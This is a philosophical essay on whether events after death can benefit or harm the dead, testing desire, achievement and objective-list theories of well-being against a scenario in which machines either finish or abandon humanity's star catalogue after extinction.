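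*The vulnerability of the dead* attributes the difference to what each story makes us notice. In Vin Gough's story, we notice decades of misery, which later fame cannot relieve. If he had instead been confident of his talent, cared little for the critics of his day and painted for posterity, then posterity's admiration would seem good for him, and its indifference would have made his work futile. The astronomers are more like this second painter, because they inherited an unfinished catalogue and worked on it knowing they would leave it unfinished.

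Belshaw might still be right about the word "harm". Fred Feldman suspected that "harm" and "benefit" have special conditions that "bad for" and "good for" lack, perhaps including that the victim exists at the time. He proposed that something is bad for a person if the life she would have had without it is better than the life she actually had. This doesn't require any change in her. If Feldman is right, the cathedral's collapse might be bad for the townspeople without harming them, and its being bad for them is enough to rank the three futures.

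### Other victims, and harm without a date

Other writers have tried to reject the dilemma's second premise by finding something that exists after death and can be worse off. Daniel Sperling proposed a "Human Subject" that always exists, though only in a "logical or non-material" way. Christopher Frugé suggested in 2022 that people continue after death as abstract objects. Heathwood asks whether such a thing is really the person. If it is, he asks how she turned into it, and if not, why its misfortunes should be hers. It also isn't conscious, so it seems to be the wrong kind of thing to have well-being. Frugé has since given up the Existence Requirement. He now holds that events can be bad for a person after her death even though nothing then exists for them to be bad for.

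Belliotti's candidate, a person's biographical life, is easier to believe in. Unlike her biological life, it can go on after she dies, and Zed's unwanted burial is part of his. But Belliotti held that although events after a death can lower the value of the life, strictly speaking they cannot harm the person.

Dees develops a similar view by comparing a life to a sculpture. In 1972 a man damaged Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, over four hundred years after Michelangelo's death. Dees thinks that we can damage a finished life in the same way, and that the damage occurs at the time of the insult rather than in the past. But the hammer broke marble, and it is much less clear what a cathedral's collapse damages when no one remains to remember the townspeople or tell their story. If it damages their lives without being bad for them, as Belliotti held, then the damage is a matter of impersonal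 value rather than well-being.

The remaining option is to deny the first premise and say that the harm has no date. Nagel had suggested something like this when he wrote that a person has a definite place and time but that the goods and ills that befall him may not. The idea appeals most to people who think that some things are bad for us whether or not we mind them. A desire theorist can date the harm to the time when the person had the desire. But if posthumous ridicule is bad for a man who never cared about ridicule, the harm can't be dated this way.

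Heathwood considers three versions of the view that harms can be undated and finds none convincing. The first, that all harms are undated, is implausible because a headache is bad for someone while it hurts. The second says that only unfelt harms that do not depend on desires are undated, but when people ridicule a living man behind his back, the natural time for the harm is the time of the ridicule. The third says that such harms have dates if the events that cause them happen during life, but not if they happen after death. This is consistent, but the only reason to adopt it seems to be to save posthumous harm. A reader who accepts it anyway can still compare the three futures, because the comparison uses lifetime well-being.

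### A catalogue finished ten thousand years later

Suppose the last human dies and the machines take ten thousand years to chart the remaining stars. If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, the final entry makes it true that, while the astronomers held their wish, it was going to be fulfilled. Their lives therefore went better than they would have in the plain ending, and they benefited while they were alive, not when the chart was finished. In Feinberg's terms, they had been playing a winning game since they took up the work.

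On Feinberg's new theory, the delay itself makes no difference, because the interest that counts is the one the astronomer had in life. His earlier theory required that interest to last as long as the work did. The harm can still vary with how much she cared. *The vulnerability of the dead* suggests that the fall of Troy a century after Priam's death might have been less bad for him, because he probably cared less about so distant a time, while a poet who wants immortal fame may care more about the year two thousand than the year two hundred.

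The value of a person's life depends on what they wanted, so a long future need not leave it forever unsettled. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* describes a philosopher whose masterpiece is destroyed after his death, turns up in a secret copy two centuries later and is forgotten again after a thousand years, so that his life appears to be good, then bad, then good, then bad. But if he wanted to be famous at some time, the secret copy fulfilled his wish, and the later neglect doesn't undo that. If he wanted to be famous forever, his wish was always going to fail. Similarly, the astronomers get their finished catalogue even if an asteroid destroys it the following week, unless they also wanted it to last. Whether the townspeople get their wish to keep their cathedral standing depends on how long they wanted it to stand.

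The consequence that Ott drew with his twins is harder to accept. The three futures are identical until the last death. An astronomer who will have a faithful successor and the same astronomer in the plain ending have the same thoughts, do the same work and die in the same bed, yet one has the better life. Someone who thinks that Nagel's betrayed man is worse off than a man with loyal friends already accepts that lives can feel the same and differ in value. But the betrayed man's surroundings differ during his lifetime, while the astronomer's differ only after her death. Pitcher has to reply that a wish about the future is fulfilled or frustrated in the future, so the difference should lie there. His definition also counts only a person's more important desires and interests. It covers the astronomer who gave her working life to the catalogue, but probably not a neighbour who once remarked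 that it would be nice to see it done.

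## Parfit's Success Theory and the question of which wishes count

Pitcher's restriction to important desires leaves a problem, because people can badly want things that have little to do with how their own lives go. Parfit took it up in Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His answer matters for the faithful successor because it limits which wishes a machine could fulfil for the good of the people who had them.

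### The stranger who recovers

Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a supposedly fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers, but Parfit never learns of it. On the simplest desire theory, which Parfit called the Unrestricted Theory, every desire counts, so the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He found this implausible and rejected the theory.

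The difficulty doesn't depend on death, since both men may be alive throughout. James Griffin made the same complaint more abstractly, arguing that our desires range so widely over the world that many of their objects can't plausibly affect our own well-being. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, calls this the problem of remote desires and says it still has no generally accepted solution.

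The last generation would have had many remote desires. Suppose a baker who never looked through a telescope longed for the star catalogue to be finished, only because he thought the project noble. If the stranger's recovery does not benefit Parfit, it is hard to see how the catalogue's completion would benefit the baker.

### Desires about one's own life

Parfit's solution was to count only desires about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory. It differs from Preference-Hedonism only in also counting preferences about features of a life that the person can't discern from the inside. If a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and they deceive him without his noticing, only the Success Theory implies that his life has gone worse.

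The restriction would be useless if people could avoid it by rephrasing their desires. Someone might want his life to be one in which all his desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about. The stranger's recovery would then help to fulfil a desire that mentions his own life, and the Success Theory would become equivalent to the Unrestricted Theory. Parfit replied that this is not really a desire about one's own life. He compared it to a *Cambridge change*, which an object undergoes whenever the true statements about it change. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, this really changes Parfit. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but this does not really change Confucius.

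The comparison with Confucius is helpful, but it can't be the test of which desires count, because events after a person's death change her only in the way that someone shaving today changes Confucius. If the Success Theory ignored all such changes, it would imply, as Belshaw holds, that nothing that happens after a person's death can be bad for her, but Parfit thought that some such events can be bad for her. He therefore has to draw the line elsewhere, and two cases about a parent give a better idea of where.

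### The exiled parent, living and dead

In the first case, a man in exile can't communicate with his children. He wants their lives to go well, but an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it. Parfit held that on the Success Theory the child's death is not bad for the exile, even if he describes his desire as wanting to live the life of someone whose children do well.

In the second case, the exile tried to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. Their lives then go badly, partly because of his mistakes. One finds that his education has made him unemployable, another has a mental breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. One of the exile's strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and he has failed. Parfit concluded that this is bad for him, although he never finds out.

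Many parents would find the verdict on the avalanche hard to accept. Still, the contrast helps explain the phrase "about one's own life". The second outcome shows whether something the man did with his life succeeded. The baker did nothing towards the catalogue, so he is like the man who met the stranger, while an astronomer who spent thirty years measuring stars is more like the parent.

The comparison is imperfect, because the children in the second case fail partly through the exile's mistakes. In the plain ending, the catalogue stops because humanity has died out, and the astronomers may have made no mistakes. An astronomer who only wanted to do her part well succeeded in all three futures. But if she wanted her work to lead to a finished catalogue, her skill alone wasn't enough, and in the plain ending that wish was not fulfilled.

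Parfit next supposed that the children's lives go badly only after the exile has died. His argument that this too would be bad for the exile has the following steps:

1. It is bad for the living exile if his attempts to be a good parent fail, although he will never know.
2. His desire to have been a successful parent is indifferent to whether its fulfilment comes before or after his death.
3. All that his death does is ensure that he will never know.
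4. By step 1, his never knowing makes no difference.
5. So it is also bad for him if his attempts fail after his death.

Parfit supported step 2 by asking himself whether he would want it to be true, even after he was dead, that he had been a successful parent, and he answered yes. But he would presumably also want the stranger to recover even after his own death, and he denied that the recovery would benefit him. From his answer we learn what he wants, but we still need step 1 to conclude that getting it is good for him.

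Step 3 looks false as it stands, because death also ends the man's existence and his desire. Parfit can give Pitcher's answer to the problem of the man's existence, since he wrote that the later failure makes it true that the man *had* a worse life. The end of the desire is a harder problem. Someone who changes his mind also loses his old desire, and it is doubtful that this desire should still count. A defender of Parfit therefore has to explain why losing a desire by dying is different.

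### Single desires and whole lives

Parfit also asked how a person's desires combine to determine how well her life goes. On *Summative* versions of the theory, each fulfilled desire adds a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one. The size of the number depends on the desire's strength, and perhaps on how long the person had it. *Global* versions count only preferences about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life.

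Parfit preferred the Global versions because of the following example. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unfulfilled for an hour, the injection is neither pleasant nor painful, and he guarantees you a lifetime's supply. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict. Suppose that each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and that your wish to be free of the drug, counted afresh every day, has a strength of 3. On a Summative theory you gain 7 units a day, so the addiction makes your life better. Parfit thought this implausible. A Global theory counts only your preference about being an addict, and so implies that the addiction makes your life worse.

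He considered a simpler repair, ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony intensely wants the agony to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the repair would imply that great pain is not bad for anyone.

Heathwood doubts that the drug case is possible. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If you crave the injection, notice it happening and still want it, the experience can't be neutral. And if it is pleasant, harmless and always available, the craving looks no worse than one for morning coffee. Heathwood also finds the definition of a global desire obscure. The young Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was as big as almost any desire, but it was not about his whole life.

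Parfit's other example is a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On a Summative theory, the drab life eventually has more total value, but Parfit did not believe that it would be better. Heathwood replies that a hundred years at about 95 per cent of the original quality seem better than fifty superb ones, that two hundred at slightly lower quality seem better still, and that enough such steps lead to the drab life. If "better than" is transitive, Parfit has to reject one of these steps or accept that the drab life is better.

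This dispute affects what a successor could do for the dead. Suppose the machines fulfil many small wishes that people had about their own lives, such as a gardener's wish that her planting diary have no gaps. Each fulfilled wish makes somebody's life slightly better on a Summative theory but adds nothing on a Global theory.

Death settles whether many global preferences are satisfied, including the preference for a long life or a happy one. Later events can still satisfy or frustrate other global preferences, such as a woman's wish to have been a good mother or to have spent her working life on something that succeeded. The catalogue would matter to an astronomer in this way if she wanted her years at the observatory, taken as a whole, to have been part of a successful project.

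In the appendix, Parfit compares an evening reading *King Lear* with an evening at a party and notes that he might be glad of whichever he chose. To compare the two, we need to know how strong his preferences would have been in each case. This complication does not affect the three futures. They differ only after the last death, so the astronomers' preferences are the same in all of them.

### Restrictions that exclude the dead

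In 1980 the philosopher Mark Overvold had proposed a different restriction, to solve a problem about self-sacrifice. If getting what we want is always good for us, it is hard to explain how someone who gladly gives up her own welfare for others has sacrificed anything. Overvold counted only desires for states of affairs that require the person to exist at the time they obtain. This excludes the stranger's recovery, which could happen whether or not Parfit was alive, and it also excludes everything that happens after a person's death. Heathwood notes that Overvold welcomed the exclusion of posthumous events, because he found it hard to see how they could serve the dead person's interests. But if we adopt the restriction partly because we already doubt that posthumous events can benefit us, it gives us no independent reason for that doubt.

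Overvold's formula may also exclude less than he wanted. *Being engaged in work that will succeed* is a state an astronomer can be in only while she exists, and whether she is in it depends on what happens later. Overvold could reply that a desire to be in this state is just a desire for the later success under another description. This is how Parfit treated the exile who wanted to live the life of someone whose children do well. Yet Parfit accepted the desire to be a successful parent, whose fulfilment depends on later events in much the same way.

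Heathwood thinks that both restrictions exclude too much. Many sports fans want their team to win as strongly as they want most things in their own lives, and their support is an important part of who they are. When the team wins, this seems good for them, even though their desire was about the team. Feinberg had denied that such a fan has a stake in the result unless he has placed a bet. If Heathwood is right, the baker's longing for a finished catalogue may count after all, and we need another explanation of why the stranger's recovery does not. Perhaps the difference is that the fan has organised part of his life around the team, whereas Parfit met the stranger only once.

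The philosopher Douglas Portmore went further in 2007 and argued that no plausible desire theory allows posthumous harm. Most desire theorists agree that they must count only desires that pertain to one's own life, but Portmore objected that nobody had given a plausible account of which desires these are that includes a desire for posthumous prestige. He also thought that a desire theory should count only desires whose fulfilment does not depend on the future, a claim closely connected with the problem of changed desires.

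Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, helps answer the first complaint. To show that posthumous harm exists, its defenders need only a sufficient condition for harm that at least some events after death meet, not a complete theory of harm. One of Asker's examples is Alice, who wants her ashes scattered on her favourite mountain but whose husband flushes them down the toilet. If desires like Alice's count, we can leave open exactly which others do.

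This is a good answer to someone who denies that posthumous harm is possible, but it is less useful for ranking the three futures. The Strong Pareto axiom requires that somebody gains and nobody loses. We can use a sufficient condition to identify an astronomer who gains from the finished catalogue. To be sure that nobody loses, we would also have to know that the townspeople's desire for the cathedral to become a ruin is of a kind that doesn't count, and we can't conclude that just because it doesn't meet a sufficient condition.

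### Aims instead of wishes

Some philosophers decide which desires count by looking at what a person did rather than at what her desire was about. Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007) sets out the Achievement View, which holds that achieving a goal can contribute to a person's well-being beyond the value of the process and of the thing achieved. To have a goal, and not just a desire, she must intend to bring it about through her own efforts. A person can want an immortal soul but can't make it her goal, because she can do nothing to get one. To achieve the goal, she must also bring it about at least partly through those efforts. If her company goes bankrupt and a rich uncle then leaves her millions, she has the money she was striving for but hasn't achieved her goal.

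On this view, Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery because he did nothing to help. T. M. Scanlon accepts a restricted version, on which only rational goals count, while Simon Keller counts crazy and immoral goals too. Keller also argues that posthumous harm is possible because our agency can extend past our deaths. A gardener who plants an oak may still be bringing about a shady lawn a century later. Portmore aimed his attack on posthumous harm at desire theories, so it does not rule out Keller's argument.

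An achievement seems to add more to a person's welfare when the person has invested more in it. Portmore compares two people who want the same outcome equally badly. Abe reasonably believes that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on his TV remote once, and Bert that he must press one for an hour a day for a year. Success seems to matter more for Bert. Keller measures investment by productive effort. Portmore objects that it would then be better for us, other things being equal, to choose to read an author whose complete works require more trips to the library. He prefers to measure investment by sacrifice. Two athletes may train equally hard for an Olympic medal, but if one loves training and has no ties at home, while the other dislikes it and misses his family, the second has more to lose if he fails.

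Portmore explains this by saying that it is good for a person if her sacrifices turn out not to have been for nothing. His main example is Dr Smith, who neglects her family for decades to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She works in secret because her research uses fetal stem cells illegally. She finds the cure, collapses on the way to publish it and dies a few days later, after an opponent of abortion has destroyed her records. She made a great discovery, but she wanted to cure people, and nobody is cured. Portmore considers this a terrible misfortune for her. She failed through no fault of her own, so her case resembles that of the astronomers in the plain ending more than the exile's does.

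However, redeeming a sacrifice can at most cancel what was bad about making it, so a redeemed sacrifice is never better than no sacrifice. An astronomer who gave up a family for the catalogue could gain a good deal from its completion. A colleague who loved every night at the telescope would have nothing to redeem. She could still benefit from the catalogue's completion if achievement is good for people in its own right, a claim that is neither part of Portmore's principle nor ruled out by it.

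### Whose achievement is the finished catalogue?

Suppose engineers built the machines to complete the catalogue, and the machines do so. The engineers intended the result and their efforts helped to produce it, which is all that Portmore's definition requires. Using a machine makes no difference, since he counts doing sums with a calculator as a way of achieving the goal of solving them. A civilization that works for ten thousand years without supervision is very different from a calculator, and the longer it makes its own decisions, the less of the result we would naturally credit to its builders. But their efforts need only be part of the cause. The astronomers whose measurements the machines used can share in the achievement too.

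The three futures share the same history until the last person dies, so the engineers did the same work even in the plain ending, where the machines never started. They may therefore have more at stake than anyone else.

Suppose an indifferent successor charts every star for its own navigation, using its own instruments and never consulting the old catalogue. As with the uncle's legacy, what the astronomers were working for has come about, but they didn't achieve it. If the successor instead starts from their catalogue, their work has contributed to the result, even though the successor pursues it for unrelated reasons. On the Achievement View, it matters whether the dead helped bring about the result, and sometimes they will have done so even when the successor is indifferent.

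A faithful successor can also fail, or nearly fail, to meet the Achievement View's condition. It might discard the old measurements as too inaccurate and start again only because the astronomers had asked for a finished catalogue. Their request would have helped to produce the catalogue, and Heathwood suggests that Zed's cremation is one of his aims simply because he made his wish known. But a request takes about as much effort as Abe's single press of a button, and Portmore thinks that Abe's success would do little or nothing for his well-being. The baker who wrote the machines a letter about the catalogue would be in the same position. If the Achievement View is right, a successor benefits the people who worked for an outcome much more than the people who merely requested it.

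### Unworthy wishes

Nothing so far rules out pointless or cruel wishes. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit added someone whose strongest preference is to cause other people as much pain as possible without being caught. On the Success Theory, these lives could be the best ones for the people who want them. People can also have such wishes about what happens after they die. A man might spend years arranging for a machine to count the grass on his lawn forever, or to deface his rival's grave.

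David Papineau would leave such wishes out. In *Can we be harmed after we are dead?* (2012), he defends the possibility of posthumous harm and holds that survivors often have reason to enhance the welfare of the dead. But as Heathwood explains, Papineau thinks an unfulfilled desire is not bad for a person if its object was unworthy of desire. Many of the things people want for the time after their deaths are worthy, so a faithful successor would still have plenty to do. A complete star catalogue and a standing cathedral would presumably count as worthy.

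But a stranger's recovery from a fatal disease is well worth wanting, so Papineau's restriction can solve the problem of remote desires only if it is combined with Parfit's restriction or the Achievement View. Papineau's restriction also moves the Success Theory towards an objective list, because it requires us to judge whether the things people want, or would want if they knew the facts, are worth wanting. The Success Theory does not require that judgement.

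### Goods and bads that nobody has to want

Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, uses an objective-list theory to defend posthumous harm. She argues against what she calls Mortality-Bounded Welfare, the thesis that no event after a person dies can harm her welfare. In her view, some human conditions have "residual boundaries", meaning that they can hold because of events after the person's death. For example, a living person can acquire a right to have something done after her death, which others can then respect or violate.

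Levenbook's central example of a bad is degradation. Sexually abusing a woman in a coma degrades her, although she is aware of nothing. Levenbook argues that abusing a corpse likewise degrades the person whose corpse it is. She takes no position on when the harm occurs. *Welfare and Harm After Death* aims to show only that posthumous events can meet what many people regard as a necessary condition for harm.

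If Levenbook is right, the dead can be worse off because of how others treat them. In the plain ending nobody is left to treat them badly, and natural damage, such as frost splitting a gravestone, does not degrade them. An indifferent successor that ground up cemeteries for minerals might degrade the dead, although it is debatable whether machines without feelings or contempt could do so. The argument could therefore count against some indifferent successors, but it gives no reason to prefer a faithful successor to the plain ending.

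The value of knowledge adds little to the case for the faithful successor either. An astronomer's measurement of a star was accurate or inaccurate when she made it, and nothing done with the catalogue later changes that. If she believed the catalogue would be finished, the faithful successor makes her belief true. But she could not have known this, and a theory on which knowledge is valuable need not count lucky guesses as valuable.

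Achievement is more promising. Von Kriegstein (2024) argues that achievement and knowledge both require success, and criticises one perfectionist theory of well-being for not being sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure. The astronomers exercised their abilities equally well in all three futures. But if the good is successful work, and not just skilful work, whether they had it can still depend on whether the catalogue is completed.

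The usual objection to objective goods is that something can't be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. Peter Railton held that what is good for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Any other view, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Heathwood suggests that objective accounts of posthumous harm are arguably alienated in this way. The objection is strong when someone never cared what happened to her body or her reputation. It would be much weaker in the case of an astronomer who cared deeply about the catalogue. Railton's condition concerns what she would find attractive if she were aware of it, so the finished catalogue is not disqualified because she will never be aware of it.

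Parfit ended his appendix with a theory that might satisfy both sides. Perhaps knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty are good for a person only when she also strongly wants them, and pleasure or desire is worth little when it is directed at the wrong things. An astronomer who loved her work meets both conditions while she is alive. But Parfit's examples are all things that a person does or experiences while she wants them, and when the machines make the last entry, the astronomer is long dead and no longer wants anything. A defender of posthumous benefit has to say that the entry completes something the astronomer was already doing, and so need not be a separate good that arrives after her death.

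## Wishes the wisher no longer holds, from Brandt to 2024

A wish can end when a person dies or changes their mind, and when people change their minds, we don't usually keep trying to give them what they used to want. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt asked readers to imagine that his six-year-old son wants to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought that someone planning to make the boy's whole life go as well as possible could more or less ignore this wish. He added that we pay no attention to our own past desires.

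Heathwood explains why Brandt's example is a serious problem for posthumous benefit, though Brandt wasn't thinking about the dead. The dead want nothing, so when the time after a person's death comes, that person no longer holds any wishes about it. If wishes stop counting once they are no longer held, the astronomers gain nothing from a finished catalogue, even if some desire theory is correct and they wanted the catalogue more than anything else. Philosophers have responded to Brandt's case in several ways, some much more favorable to posthumous benefit than others.

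### Counting only desires that last

According to Concurrentism, the simplest response, getting what we want benefits us only if we still want it when it comes. If a man wants dry weather for tomorrow's match, rain is bad for him only if he still wants it dry during the match. Brandt's son then loses nothing by skipping the roller coaster. The astronomers also gain nothing from the catalogue, and as far as desires go, the three futures are equally good for everyone who ever lived.

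Choo's *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) gives reasons to doubt Concurrentism. In one example, Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how she sounded. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. If she did, this seems good for her, although her desire and the singing are decades apart. Choo also compares time to distance, as Nagel does, since desire theorists already accept that events far away can be good or bad for a person.

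Choo rejects Concurrentism but still denies that the astronomers benefit. His second case is Gary, who at twenty-one wants to live in Japan. Gary loses interest in his late twenties, and at thirty his company posts him there anyway. He doesn't mind going, but it is hard to believe that his life goes better because he once wanted this. Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying desires we no longer hold does affect our well-being. Anyone who shares Choo's reaction to Gary but thinks that the astronomers benefit has to explain why losing interest rules out a benefit when dying does not.

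### Desires with a condition attached

One explanation appeals to desires that are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to go for a walk this evening, but only if I still feel like it then. If I don't, staying at home is no loss to me. As Asker puts it, the desire is cancelled, so it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. If the six-year-old's wish was of this kind, Brandt's verdict follows. Wishes about the time after death are different, because nobody wants to be cremated only on condition that she still wants it when the cremation takes place.

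Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, suspects that few of our desires have such complicated contents. People who seem to have dropped a desire may still have it but want something else more. Even if conditional desires are common, living people also have unconditional ones, and these can fade too. When he was young, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want this when he grew up. Asker gives the example of a Buddhist who wants to remain one in old age even if she has lost her faith by then.

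Heathwood uses this against the proposal. Suppose someone had asked Brandt's son at six whether he wanted the ride at fifty even if he would no longer want it then, and he had emphatically said yes. Staying on the ground at fifty still seems to do him no harm at all. The philosopher Harriet Baber would have to disagree, because she thinks that fulfilling past unconditional desires contributes to well-being. An Oxford talk, *Past Desires and Well-being*, argues that desire theorists must reject her view.

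David Boonin tries to make it easier to accept that frustrating a desire can harm someone who no longer holds it. In one example, Chris has wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand he comes to prefer easy listening. Boonin distinguishes making the rest of a person's life go worse from making that person's life as a whole go worse. Playing easy listening makes the rest of Chris's life go better. If his old desire was unconditional, it also leaves his life as a whole with one more frustrated desire, which Boonin finds acceptable. The distinction suits the dead because their lives as a whole can still be assessed, even though they have no remaining life. But it only helps readers who objected to the idea that easy listening spoils Chris's birthday. Asker points out that others find it implausible that the music harms him at all.

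### Changing one's mind and dying

Asker's own solution is to distinguish abandoning a desire from losing it involuntarily. Someone who changes her mind abandons the desire, even if the change happens gradually and without much thought. Someone who dies, or suffers sudden brain damage, does not. Asker's principle, which Steven Luper had defended in similar forms, says that an event harms a person if:

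1. she wants something to be true,
2. the event makes it false, and
3. she will not abandon the desire before the time it concerns.

A matching principle covers benefits. Chris gave up his wish for rock music, so the two principles don't imply that easy listening harms him. The astronomers still wanted the catalogue when they died, so the principles imply that they benefit when the machines finish it.

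The best evidence for the distinction is a case with both kinds of loss. Andy wants his family to recite Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" on his eightieth birthday. After careful thought, he decides he would prefer "On Aging". A few days before the party, he has a stroke that leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry. It seems clear that his family should read "On Aging", but if both wishes counted equally, it would make no difference to Andy which poem they read. Asker argues that this is because the wish Andy replaced no longer counts, while the one that lasted until the stroke does. The verdict is the same for Alex, who wants a poem read at his funeral and changes his choice before he dies. Boonin's distinction can't separate Alex's two wishes, since a funeral can affect only his life as a whole.

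Portmore had objected that a principle like this can be arbitrary. If Alex kept switching between the poems, its verdict would depend on which he happened to favour when he died. A person might also drop a lifelong ambition because of a sudden infatuation, and it seems odd that the ambition should then count for nothing. Asker replies that the principle gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't imply that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless. To exclude flighty desires, she suggests adding a fourth condition, that the desire be stable and long-standing. The principle would still easily cover an astronomer who measured stars for thirty years and died hoping that someone would finish the job. If she had given up on the project in old age, the principle would leave open whether completing it benefits her.

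Heathwood has a more awkward case, in which Brandt's son loses his desire by hitting his head rather than by changing his mind. On Asker's account his old wish should count, but it still seems that we can ignore it on his birthday.

The view that *Remaining True to Ourselves* calls the Status Model may draw the line in a better place. On this view, it is inappropriate to appeal to a person's former values while she can still value things, but they can matter once she has lost that capacity. The son who hit his head can still tell us whether he fancies a roller coaster, and Gary can tell us that he doesn't care about Japan. After his stroke, Andy has no view about poems that could replace his old one, and the dead have no views at all. On this account, an old wish lapses because the person has a present point of view, however she came to lose the wish. However, the model concerns living patients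 with severe impairments, and the essay accepts only part of it. The model explains why nothing overrides a dead astronomer's wish, but not how fulfilling the wish can be good for her.

Munch argues in *What We Owe Past Selves* that because we should respect the privacy of the dead, we should sometimes respect the privacy of our own past selves. A defender of posthumous benefit could similarly argue that the childhood wish for a roller coaster still counts. That would be consistent, but the defender would have to reject Brandt's very plausible verdict that the wish doesn't count.

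The same distinction matters for Parfit, who held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. The dead no longer care about anything, so it may seem to follow that it doesn't matter whether later events fulfil their desires. This would be hard to reconcile with his claim that an exile is worse off if his children's lives fail after he dies. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, a 2005 article, Luper suspected that many of Parfit's readers took him to be committed to something like this argument, and named Mark Vorobej, who had published an article on past desires in 1998. Luper replied that the argument is subtly equivocal and doesn't commit Parfit to the conclusion. The equivocation is probably in the phrase "no longer care about", which fits both the grown Parfit, who had lost interest in being a poet, and someone who cared until she died. Parfit's claim about desires is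 plausible in the first case, but the argument needs it to be true in the second. Luper also had doubts about Parfit's case for the claim itself.

### Harms that are over

Another response is that the son's frustrated wish is bad for him, but the harm lies in the past. Heathwood illustrates this with a case from Parfit. A patient learns that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Both are equally painful, and he will remember neither. Most people in his position would hope for the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. Similarly, not riding the roller coaster might harm the son at the age of six, when he wanted the ride, but give him no reason to ride it at fifty.

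Heathwood warns that even if this shows posthumous harm is real, such harm may not matter, because past harms may give nobody any reason to act. The machines could then disregard an astronomer's frustrated wish, as the patient disregards yesterday's operation.

Whether anyone besides the patient may take this attitude is debatable. Suppose a hospital inspector reads the files of two patients who have gone home, one after ten hours of agony and the other after one hour. She would surely judge that the first had the worse time, and it would be strange to call them equal because both operations are over. The patient's preference seems to come from relief at having nothing left to go through, which the inspector has no reason to feel because she never faced an operation. Someone who gave no weight to past harm would also have to say, once humanity was gone, that it made no difference whether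 the last generation had lived happily or in misery. Ranking the three futures means comparing whole histories, so the inspector seems a better model than the patient.

Philosophers disagree about the patient's attitude too. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* lists several, including Heathwood, who think it is at least rationally permissible to care more about future pains and pleasures than past ones. If it is only permissible, rationality doesn't require anyone to discount the past. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit said he was inclined to think that the passage of time is a myth, which supports caring equally about past and future experiences. Heathwood also says that the bias is less obviously rational for unfelt harms such as frustrated desires, and that past harms may matter somewhat even if they matter less than future ones.

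If outsiders should not discount past harms, then both the benefit to the astronomers and the old wish for a roller coaster matter. Brandt asked what an outsider planning the boy's lifetime well-being should do. Such a planner would then have to give the wish some weight, which Brandt denied. The appeal to time bias therefore can't both explain his verdict and give anyone a reason to fulfil the wishes of the dead.

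### Past preferences in a moral sum

Preference utilitarians think we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, so they have to decide whether to count the preferences people used to have. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds every answer unsatisfactory. Excluding all past preferences would be easy to justify if the only value in getting what we want were the pleasure it gives us. But he wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows about it, and a theory that ignored such preferences would leave out much of what people care about. Counting past preferences at full strength also has odd results. Suppose Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If her earlier preference counts in full, it outweighs her current one.

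Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between two worlds. One contains living beings whose wishes for pleasant experiences come true. In the other, everyone has died, but the things they wanted exist. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, a utilitarian who counts past preferences in full should choose the empty world. He finds this counterintuitive, and the case is a good reason to be wary of ranking a faithful successor above human survival. It has much less force when the alternative is extinction with no successor, because no living person's preferences are then at stake. He considers counting past preferences only when they don't compete with present ones, but rejects this rule because he thinks intrinsic value can't depend on whether preferences compete. Even under that rule, the astronomers' wishes would count.

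Krister Bykvist is more optimistic and thinks preference utilitarians can solve the problem without excluding preferences just because they are past. Dennis McKerlie raised difficulties for his theory, and Bykvist conceded some of them in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007). In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (2022), he considers someone who in youth prefers her adventurous life to the quiet one she expects later, and who in old age prefers the quiet one. If her attitudes set the standard, it is unclear which period is better for her, and her death would not resolve the conflict, though it would prevent new ones.

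The successor would still have to choose between a dead person's earlier and later wishes. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom describes a painter who must choose a colour for a wall long after the deaths of Alice and Bob, who lived for two hours each. Alice always wanted yellow, while Bob wanted blue for an hour and then green for an hour. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, a desire's weight should be proportional to how long the person held it. At one unit per minute, Bob's abandoned wish for blue counts as much as his last wish for green, at 60 units each, and Alice's wish for yellow gets 120, so the painter should choose yellow.

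This conflicts with Asker's treatment of Andy and Alex. In another of Bostrom's cases, a sailor wants all his life to be buried at sea, but in his last week he asks to be buried beside his wife. Bostrom offers several reasons to respect the later wish, for instance that it may be better informed. If no such reason applies, he accepts that someone who cares only about satisfying desires should bury the sailor at sea.

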